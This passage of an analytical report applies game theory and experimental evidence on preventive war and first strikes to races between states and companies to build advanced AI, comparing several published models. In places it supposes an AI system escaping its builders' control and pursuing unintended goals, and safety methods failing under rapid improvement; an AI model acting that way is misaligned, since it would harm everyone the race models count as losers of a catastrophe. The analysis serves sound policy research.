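Counts that include preventive wars are much higher. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The share rose from at most 18 per cent in the nineteenth century to at least 30 per cent after 1945. If Reiter's count is roughly right, nearly all of these wars were preventive. The range is wide because scholars disagree about how to classify a war, and leaders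 who start one usually claim they had to.

The rate of war is even higher among cases chosen because a rising power challenged a ruling one. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that Graham Allison found 16 such cases and counted war in 12. A list of famous challenges probably leaves out many peaceful shifts in power, which would make war look more likely than it is.

Counting only wars can instead make first-strike advantages look harmless, because states may settle the disputes in which they would otherwise have struck. Powell, for example, argues that a side can concede rather than attack. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 100 might give such a large advantage to going first that a crisis would lead to a pre-emptive attack half the time. The other 900 lead to ordinary wars 2 per cent of the time, which makes 18 wars. If states let every dispute become a crisis,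 50 of the 68 wars would be pre-emptive. If they settled 98 of the 100 dangerous disputes early, only one of 19 wars would be pre-emptive. That is about the share Reiter found, even though a crisis in one of the dangerous disputes would still lead to an attack half the time.

The evidence on nuclear war is even thinner, because no nuclear power has launched a nuclear first strike on another. Suppose there have been 20 crises in which a first strike might have happened. If the risk were 14 per cent per crisis, the chance of getting through all 20 without a strike would still be about 5 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

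Researchers have also compared pairs of states. If the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, two nuclear powers should fight each other less often than a nuclear power and a non-nuclear state do. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, cite two studies, from 1982 and 2009, that found this pattern and a 2015 study by Bell and Miller that found evidence against it. States don't acquire nuclear weapons at random, so the pairs may differ in other ways that affect how often they fight.

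### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes test a narrower prediction, that a state will use force before a rival's weapon is ready if it expects to lose enough by waiting. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

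*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. It found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the weapon was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. A 2020 reproduction using the original data and code gave the same estimate for past conflict, which rules out a mistake in that calculation but not in the choice of cases.

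Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. This agrees with the two-stage game if the retaliation is smaller than the loss a state expects from waiting. It would conflict with the models only if states attacked despite expecting unacceptable damage in return, and a country without nuclear weapons can rarely inflict that much damage.

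The strikes on Iran in June 2025 fit this pattern. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. Iran had an autocratic government and a long history of violent conflict with Israel. It retaliated with missiles against Israel and an American base in Qatar, but it couldn't threaten either attacker with nuclear weapons. Analysts disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed the Iranian programme. The length of the delay matters a great deal in the two-stage game, because an attack that only postpones the weapon may leave the attacker with a more determined rival.

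Expected retaliation can still hold an attacker back. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but did not. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in response. The data set includes attacks that were considered but not carried out, which makes it more useful than a list of attacks alone. It can't include programmes that governments never started because they expected an attack.

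### Stag hunts and first strikes in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs and randomly assign people to different versions of a game, which historians can't do. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had students play a stag hunt with changing partners. A safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. A risky choice earned 1,000 if the partner also made it and nothing otherwise, so it was better only if the partner was more than 80 per cent likely to make it. The safe choice was therefore risk-dominant, and in the later rounds nearly all pairs settled on it, although both players would have earned more if both had made the risky choice.

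When both players could announce their plans beforehand, about nine in ten pairs reached the better outcome. But such announcements are easier to trust in this game than between armed rivals, because a player who plans to play safe gets 800 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by lying. A state that plans to strike wants its rival to hold back, and so has a reason to lie.

Other experiments let people attack each other. In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), each player received 1,500 yen and a button they could press within 60 seconds. Pressing it cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

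Suppose the other player presses with probability q and, when both press, each is equally likely to be faster. The expected payoff is then 1,500 − 1,000q for waiting and 1,400 − 450q for pressing. Pressing is better when q is above 18 per cent, so it is the risk-dominant choice. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the experiment with 1,000 yen for each player and a loss of 500 yen, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent.

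| Experiment | Players | Pressing pays if the chance of attack exceeds | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 32 | 18% | 50% |
| Same study, only one player has a button | 26 | Never | 4% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 132 | 18% | 30% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 176 | 33% | 19% |

The second row is the best evidence that people attacked out of fear. Someone who enjoyed hurting others would have pressed the button when the other player had none, but only one person in 26 did. Of the 34 people who pressed in the 2017 experiment, 17 said they preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack, 5 said they preferred the attack, and the rest were indifferent.

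Most players in the two larger experiments didn't press, so risk dominance predicts too many attacks. The models can explain this if people dislike doing harm. In the 2017 game, a player who would give up 100 yen to avoid harming someone should press only if the chance of being attacked is above about 57 per cent.

The players' fear was sometimes justified. In the first study, where half the players pressed, pressing had an expected payoff of 1,175 yen, compared with 1,000 yen for waiting. In the 2017 experiment, so few players pressed that waiting was the better choice.

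The drop to 19 per cent suggests that people strike less when they have less to lose from an attack, but other differences between the studies could explain it. In 2017, 30 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women pressed, a gap the researchers hadn't expected. *Preemptive Strikes* gives better evidence on fear because it describes two experiments that varied the risk of attack directly. A higher risk led to more strikes.

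Students risking a few dollars' worth of yen may not behave like leaders risking a city. Governments also decide as groups, and *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one.

### Arming and striking in the same game

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a longer game in which a player could destroy the other's earnings in any of many rounds. Striking brought no gain except protection from attack. They found no striking out of pure nastiness, yet up to 80 per cent of players struck in some conditions.

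In a 2019 experiment with 228 students in Australia, Abbink and colleagues added the option of buying weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90 per cent of later earnings. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both, as in mutual assured destruction. Attackers gained no money from a strike, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, should have bought no rockets and never attacked.

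| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, and players can trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

The first version supports the distinction between racing and being deterred, because the threat of retaliation kept evenly armed players from attacking but did not stop them from racing. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, wasting AU$12 each, and neither struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap opened.

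Most buyers in the first two versions said they wanted rockets for protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to attack. But players could have a financial reason to strike as well as fear. A player who expected to match a rival's purchases for ten more rounds could save AU$8.50 by spending AU$1.50 on a strike.

Pairs were more peaceful when players couldn't see each other's rockets. In 16 pairs with hidden rockets, one player at some point had more rockets than the other without knowing it, and none of these players attacked. But hiding the rockets didn't reduce spending on them.

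The effect of an unequal start depended on the size of the gap. Of the 21 strikes in the third version, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart and one more purchase could have reversed the lead. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's argument that a much stronger side has little to fear from waiting. But unlike the weaker side in their model, the weaker player here could not inflict losses on an attacker and depended on the stronger player's goodwill.

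Trade reduced the share of pairs in which a player struck from 70 to 27 per cent. In each round the players could divide AU$7 if they agreed on the shares, and a strike ended all later trade. Most split the money equally, and having more rockets made little difference to a player's share.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

In a 2022 experiment, Abbink and colleagues tested Fearon's argument on 470 students in China. A rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and later a share of another 10. The declining player could accept each offer or fight for all 20, which cost each side 5 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning a fight was 80 per cent at first and 30 per cent later.

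Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could give at most 10 in the first stage and could not guarantee more later, so an opponent who wanted to maximise average earnings should always have fought. The predictions were different when the odds or costs changed, or when the rising player could make a binding promise.

| Version of the game | Average value of fighting at once | Predicted rate of war | Actual rate |
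|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 11 | 100% | 57% |
| Declining player's first chance is 70% | 9 | 0% | 41% |
| War costs each side 1 | 15 | 100% | 72% |
| War costs each side 9 | 7 | 0% | 27% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | 11 | 0% | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | 100% | 29% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 11 | 100% | 37% |

Players fought more often when fighting was worth more, as the theory predicts, but their behaviour didn't change sharply at 10 tokens, perhaps partly because war was a gamble between winning 15 tokens and losing 5, so a cautious player might prefer a certain 10. An offer of 10 also gave each player half of everything, which many probably thought fair. When war cost 9 tokens, it almost disappeared in later rounds, as rising players learned to offer all 10 tokens at the start.

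Chatting beforehand halved the rate of war, even though nothing the players said was binding. Binding promises helped less than the theory predicts because many rising players didn't promise enough. In 42 per cent of rounds they promised fewer than the 11 tokens that would have matched the value of fighting. The declining player fought in 60 per cent of those rounds, compared with 32 per cent of rounds in which the rising player promised 11 or more.

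## Does a shared risk of losing control of AI stop a race?

Deterrence needs a gap between having a weapon and using it, so that the threat of retaliation has time to work. Hunter Ash sees no such gap with AGI, because he thinks building it and "firing" it are one act. If he is right, a state that had kept to a treaty could not respond to a rival's AGI by starting to build its own, because it would already have lost.

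The danger of the technology itself might deter states from racing, as the threat of retaliation can. The builders could lose control of their system, leaving them unable to stop it from pursuing goals they never intended. This would harm both sides, whichever had built it. Ash thinks this risk could hold states back only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%." In several recent models, the threshold is much lower. Another model implies that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way.

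### How likely must a catastrophe be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash with a small model. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gains V and the loser loses V. If the winner loses control, each side loses D. Here q is the chance that the winner loses control (1 − π in the earlier notation). If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, both get 0.

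Suppose first that B refrains. A gets (1 − q)V − qD by building and 0 by refraining, so it does better to refrain when

q > V/(V + D).

If B builds, A gets −qD by building too, since its chances of winning and losing cancel out. If A refrains, it gets −(1 − q)V − qD. Building is better by (1 − q)V, whatever the size of D, because A faces the same expected loss of qD either way.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below V/(V + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

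Passing the limit makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but the two sides may still race. If A thinks B will build with probability r, A should refrain only when (1 − r)qD is greater than (1 − q)V. Restraint is risk-dominant only if this holds at r = 0.5, which requires q to exceed 2V/(2V + D). With the table's values of V = 1 and D = 9, that is about 18 per cent.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Build alone | Left behind | Both build | Refrain if the chance that the rival builds is below |
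|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Never refrain |
| 10% | 0 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0% |
| 15% | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.35 | 37% |
| 20% | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 56% |
| 50% | −4 | −5 | −4.5 | 89% |

The essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. It concludes from these estimates that an agreement with China should be possible. With these payoffs, though, a side that sees a 10 per cent risk is indifferent between racing and refraining even if it is certain that its rival will refrain. At 15 per cent, it would still need to be fairly confident that its rival will refrain before doing so itself.

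Ash's main worry is how bad it would be to lose. The essay correctly replies that this can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the limit of V/(V + D) compares building alone with mutual restraint, and a side that does either doesn't lose the race. But fear of losing does make restraint harder to reach. If losing costs 3V instead of V, restraint becomes risk-dominant only when q is above 25 per cent, up from 18. If losing costs much less than winning gains, for instance because the winner shares most of the loser's values, the game can become a deadlock. With a loss of only 0.2V, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint as long as q is below about 4 per cent.

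The assumption that the harm from a catastrophe would far exceed the benefit of winning is also disputable. A commenter on the essay noted that the winner might gain control of vast resources far beyond the Earth, which some people would value as highly as they fear extinction. A leader might also hope that ASI would stop his own ageing. For anyone who sees the stakes this way, the limit moves back towards 50 per cent.

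The model also favours racing by assuming that only the winner's system matters, since the first ASI would defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. The essay's author accepts in a comment that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, restraint might become the only equilibrium. If the second system is just as likely to escape control and just as deadly, joining a rival's race adds a new danger. Once q is above V/D, or 11 per cent in the example, A then does better to refrain even if B builds. If the loser has only an even chance of finishing its system, the threshold is 22 per cent.

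### Going slower instead of stopping

In that model, restraint means nobody builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, instead assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each country decides only whether to proceed at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents loss of control, misuse, war and other shared dangers.

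If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the cost is c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and what the report calls a coordination game, or stag hunt, if the cost is larger.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and the slower country has a 25 per cent chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20.

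| Shared cost (c) | Both at baseline | Accelerate alone | Left behind | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Stag hunt |

With c at 30, a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to accelerate. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when c is above 40, twice the gain from accelerating. In the essay's model, the gain from racing is (1 − q)V and the shared cost is qD. In both models, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the shared cost exceeds the gain, and risk-dominant when it exceeds twice the gain.

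In the RAND model, the size of the prize matters only to the extent that accelerating improves a country's chance of winning it. If accelerating raised that chance from 50 to just 55 per cent, the gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 4, and a much smaller danger would be enough to make restraint an equilibrium.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that it assumes both countries see the same costs and benefits. If they don't, a country that worries little about the risk can draw a more worried one into a race. Suppose one country thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, and each knows what the other thinks. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would have liked to hold back, but because its rival accelerates, it gets 10 by holding back and 30 by accelerating, so it accelerates too.

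### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that the two sides are equal. Each state either pauses to make its system as safe as possible or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both sides C. The more capable state is more likely to win, and a state that races while its rival pauses gets an extra boost.

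In the paper's first case, the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. A mutual pause can therefore hold only if C is at least 1.6.

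A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Its pause therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. For that state, the lower risk outweighs the smaller chance of winning once C is above 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust. Both states race below that range, in the world of Preemption, and both pause above it, in Safe Harmony. If one state has a large enough lead, a fourth world called Subversion appears, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The thresholds in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

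| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption (both race) | Trust (both race or both pause) | Subversion (only the laggard races) | Safe Harmony (both pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the last row, the laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. It races unless it regards a catastrophe as very bad. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to accept a 15 per cent risk of one.

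A lead thus raises the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 3.6, because the laggard has little to gain from a pause. But it lowers the cost at which a mutual pause is the only equilibrium from 8.9 to 3.6, because the leader no longer needs to trust the laggard before pausing.

Uncertainty about who will win also helps. If capability and speed count for less, so that a state racing against an equal but paused rival wins only 68 per cent of the time, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so this uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. Real doubt about whether ASI is possible would reduce both the prize and the danger, so its effect is less clear.

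A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the thresholds. If the loser still gets 0.3, C must exceed 0.8 for a mutual pause between equal states to be possible, and 5.9 for it to be the only equilibrium.

In the model, a state may pause alone only because a paused state can still win the race, which makes it closer to a very careful developer than to a state that has banned the work. If pausing meant having no chance of winning, the danger would be 15 per cent whether or not the state joined its rival's race, so it would not stop on its own at any value of C. The threshold for a mutual pause would rise to 2.3, which is the essay's condition with q at 15 per cent when both models use the same scale.

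The 15 per cent risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, the threshold for joining a mutual pause between equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

The paper argues that states are moving towards the range where a pause makes sense, because they now think losing control would be worse than they once did. As evidence it cites open letters from researchers, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but they don't establish whether a government's C is above or below 1.6, because officials can worry about a catastrophe and still value winning more highly.

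### Do the reasons for racing also make it more dangerous?

So far, this report has treated the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe as independent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that they rise together. Advocates of an American race to ASI assume that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else follows from them.

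If ASI could overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten a state's own existence, so D must be very large. Loss of control also becomes more likely. A state could pull decisively ahead of every rival only if its systems improved extremely fast, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. Control methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw money and people away from safety work.

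In the essay's terms, a larger V favours racing by raising the limit V/(V + D), but D and q rise too. Suppose that with slow progress V = 1, D = 9 and q = 5 per cent. The limit is then 10 per cent, and because q is below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If rapid progress tripled both V and D, the limit would stay at 10 per cent. The game would become a stag hunt if q rose to 20 per cent, but it would remain a prisoner's dilemma if q rose only to 8 per cent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows the direction of the change but not which game results.

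Two other dangers in their account strengthen the case for restraint without relying on q. A rival might go to war to stop the project. A state that kept control of its ASI might also lose its political system, because the few people in charge of the project would have as decisive an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. For a government that races to protect democracy, that risk lowers V. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post by Grace (2026), likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

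Katzke and Futerman also explain how a state that cares only about its own survival could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it should build ASI, since 10 per cent is less than 20.

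The answer changes if extinction is worse than domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 10, and the Chinese system carries the same 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is 1 from building and 0.38 from holding back. When there were fears that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

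Katzke and Futerman argue, without relying on Compton's view, that the 20 per cent can change. If American restraint, backed by a way of checking on China, brought it below 10 per cent, a state concerned only with its own survival would also hold back. They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, but their payoff table doesn't match that description. Read in the usual way, it gives a state 2 if it cooperates while its rival defects, and 1 if both defect. Cooperating would then be best whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other. Swapping the 2 and the 0 in the table gives the game described in the text, in which a state holds back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race.

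### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from similar ingredients. In his model, two sides are already racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains V, and otherwise both sides lose D. If the side that comes second gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

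The catastrophe term appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when each side compares them. Each side therefore prefers to lead whenever V > I/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A side deciding on its own would compare the leader's payoff with 0 and deploy only if V were above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same formula. But waiting, which is safe in the nuclear case, exposes a side in Tan's race to its rival's mistakes.

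With I = 1 and π = 0.8:

| Damage from catastrophe (D) | Leading beats following if V is above | Deploying breaks even if V is above | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region." If V is 5 and D is 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 17 by deploying, but deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower. The Lowy Institute makes the argument without equations in an article, writing that mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition." In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a comparable result in a separate model, in which firms race if the market is above a critical size, even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI.

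Two steps in Tan's algebra need correcting, though his main results still hold. First, his condition for the suicide region to exist contains V, but neither threshold does. Comparing the thresholds directly shows that when the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever D is greater than 0. His condition instead tests whether a particular prize is too small to break even. Second, he defines the region's width as the pre-emption threshold minus the break-even threshold, which is negative. Subtracting in the other order gives a width of (1 − π)D/π, which grows with D, as he says.

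A wider region doesn't mean more racing, because the lower threshold stays at 1.25 and the same sides deploy in the same circumstances. If V is 10, a side that deploys can expect a gain when D is 20 and a loss when D is 100, but in Tan's model it deploys in both cases.

The cancellation also applies only to the size of the catastrophe. A lower chance of success, π, makes the prize less likely, so the pre-emption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 if π falls from 80 to 50 per cent. This restraint is still weak because, with V at 10, leading is better than following once π reaches 10 per cent. A side would then deploy a system that was 90 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe.

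### Could both sides wait?

Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They model the period before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to take part, while he models the moment of deployment and assumes the rival is accelerating.

Once the rival accelerates, the shared loss c cancels in their model too, because a country then suffers it whatever it does. It also cancels in the essay's model. The three models therefore give the same result for a side that is certain its rival will go ahead. But Tan's equations, like the British railway memorandum of 1903, leave out the case in which neither side acts.

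We can add that case to his model by giving both sides 0 if neither deploys. Suppose also that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first pays I. With I = 1 and π = 0.8 as before, the game depends on V as follows:

| V if D = 20 | V if D = 100 | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 | Harmony |
| 1.25 to 6.25 | 1.25 to 26.25 | Stag hunt |
| 6.25 to 11.25 | 26.25 to 51.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
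| Above 11.25 | Above 51.25 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is the same range of values as the stag hunt. Within it, a side will deploy at a loss if it expects its rival to deploy, as Tan says, but will wait if it expects its rival to wait. A larger D widens this range. Tan sees that as bad news because he assumes that the rival will deploy. If the rival might wait, a wider range means that mutual restraint can survive for larger prizes.

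In Tan's paper, the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock is also the point at which a planner who cared equally about both sides would deploy. Below it, one side may gain by deploying while the two together lose. For example, if V is 8 and D is 20, the leader expects to gain 1.4 and the follower to lose 4. Even this planner ignores everyone outside the two competing states, who would also suffer in a catastrophe.

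Tan expects V to grow as AI improves, which makes mutual waiting harder to sustain. Suppose V is 6 this year and will be 6.5 next year, and D is 20. Next year V will be above 6.25, so both sides will try to deploy, and each can expect to get −1.9. A side that deploys now can expect −0.2 instead, so it does. Its rival can foresee this and would do better to deploy earlier still. Deployment moves earlier, by the same reasoning as for Fudenberg and Tirole's firms, to a date when V is only a little above 1.25.

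If D is 100 and both sides are certain that someone will deploy next year, deploying now yields −16.2 and waiting yields −17.9. Deploying now is therefore better by 1.7, the same as when D was 20. So the cancellation effect returns whenever a later deployment is certain.

It disappears again if there is some doubt that anyone will ever deploy. Suppose that if nobody deploys next year, nobody ever will. A side should then deploy now if it thinks the chance of a deployment next year is above 11 per cent when D is 20, or above 91 per cent when D is 100. A larger catastrophe therefore makes a side more willing to wait, as long as it believes the catastrophe might never happen.

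Waiting can also make the technology safer. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, but his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and so leave out this improvement. In the example, even a side that is certain the technology will be deployed next year should wait if π will have risen enough by then. The required rise is about 7 percentage points when D is 20 and less than 2 when D is 100.

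In Tan's setting, both sides can therefore keep waiting only if each believes either that the race may never be finished or that delay will make the first system safer. Without one of these beliefs, a growing prize ends the waiting however terrible a catastrophe would be, and it may do so long before deployment breaks even.

The same distinction matters for Tan's prediction about "warning shots," limited AI disasters that many people expect to shock governments into cooperating. He argues that they will not slow the race, because they raise estimates of D and D has cancelled out. This follows if each side remains sure that the other will deploy. If a side isn't sure, a higher D lets it wait with less confidence that its rival will wait too. A disaster might also change each government's beliefs about whether the other will deploy, since each would know that the other had seen it.

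### The side that thinks it is safer

The size of the catastrophe stops cancelling out in another way if a side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Let π₁ be the chance that its own system is safe and π₂ the chance that the rival's is. The advantage of leading over following becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, an extra reason to race that grows with D. With D at 100, a side that thinks its system is 1 percentage point safer gets a premium of 1, enough to offset the whole cost of deploying. It would want to be first even if the prize were tiny. The people most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to race. Tan gives the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples of leaders who have justified their work this way.

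The premium can be justified. If someone is certain to deploy and one side is safer, everyone is better off if that side goes first. But both sides can believe they are the safer one. If two equally safe developers each overrate their own safety by 5 percentage points, each would see a premium of 5 when D is 100, although neither would reduce the danger by winning.

Like the cancellation effect, the premium depends on what the rival will do. Suppose V = 5, D = 100 and a side thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe. If it thinks the same of its rival's system, it should deploy only if it is more than 85 per cent sure that the rival will deploy if it doesn't. If it thinks the rival's system is only 70 per cent likely to be safe, that threshold falls to 57 per cent. Doubts about a rival's competence can therefore lead a side to race when its suspicion that the rival will deploy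 would not be enough on its own.

The comparison also has to use the system that a side would deploy in a hurry. If cutting its testing to get ahead lowers a side's chance of success from 80 to 65 per cent while the rival's stays at 70, the premium becomes −5. That loss outweighs the 3.25 the side can expect from the prize, so it would do better to let the rival go first.

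## What do race models imply for competing AI companies?

A side that cuts testing to get ahead may end up with a less safe system than its rival's. In models of competing companies, each company's main choice is how much safety to give up for speed.

Companies also compete under different conditions from states. A company can't make a rival's lead worthless by threatening unacceptable damage in return, as a state with a second-strike capability can. It also has less to fear from coming second, because it would mostly lose profits and influence. So when catastrophe seems unlikely, a race between companies is more likely to be a deadlock than a race between states. Several companies compete at once, so an agreement between two of them may not be enough. But a government can change the payoffs of every company under its laws, and no authority can do that for rival states.

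### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that several later papers extend. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

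A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity can reflect the advantage of being first rather than hatred, so it may be low if that advantage is small. Sharing the prize would lower it further.

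Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level at least Δ lower. It would then get about s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at or below Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's system has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster if enmity is 1, and a 40 per cent chance if enmity is 0.5.

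If the two best teams are equally capable, each takes fewer precautions than the other to get ahead, until neither takes any. Disaster is then certain, and every team's payoff is 0. With only two teams, full precautions by both would have given each an even chance of winning safely.

### Why more rivals and more knowledge can be dangerous

In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. If µ is 2, the largest possible gap in capability is twice the speed that a team gives up by taking full precautions. A larger µ makes skimping on safety less useful. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

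| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

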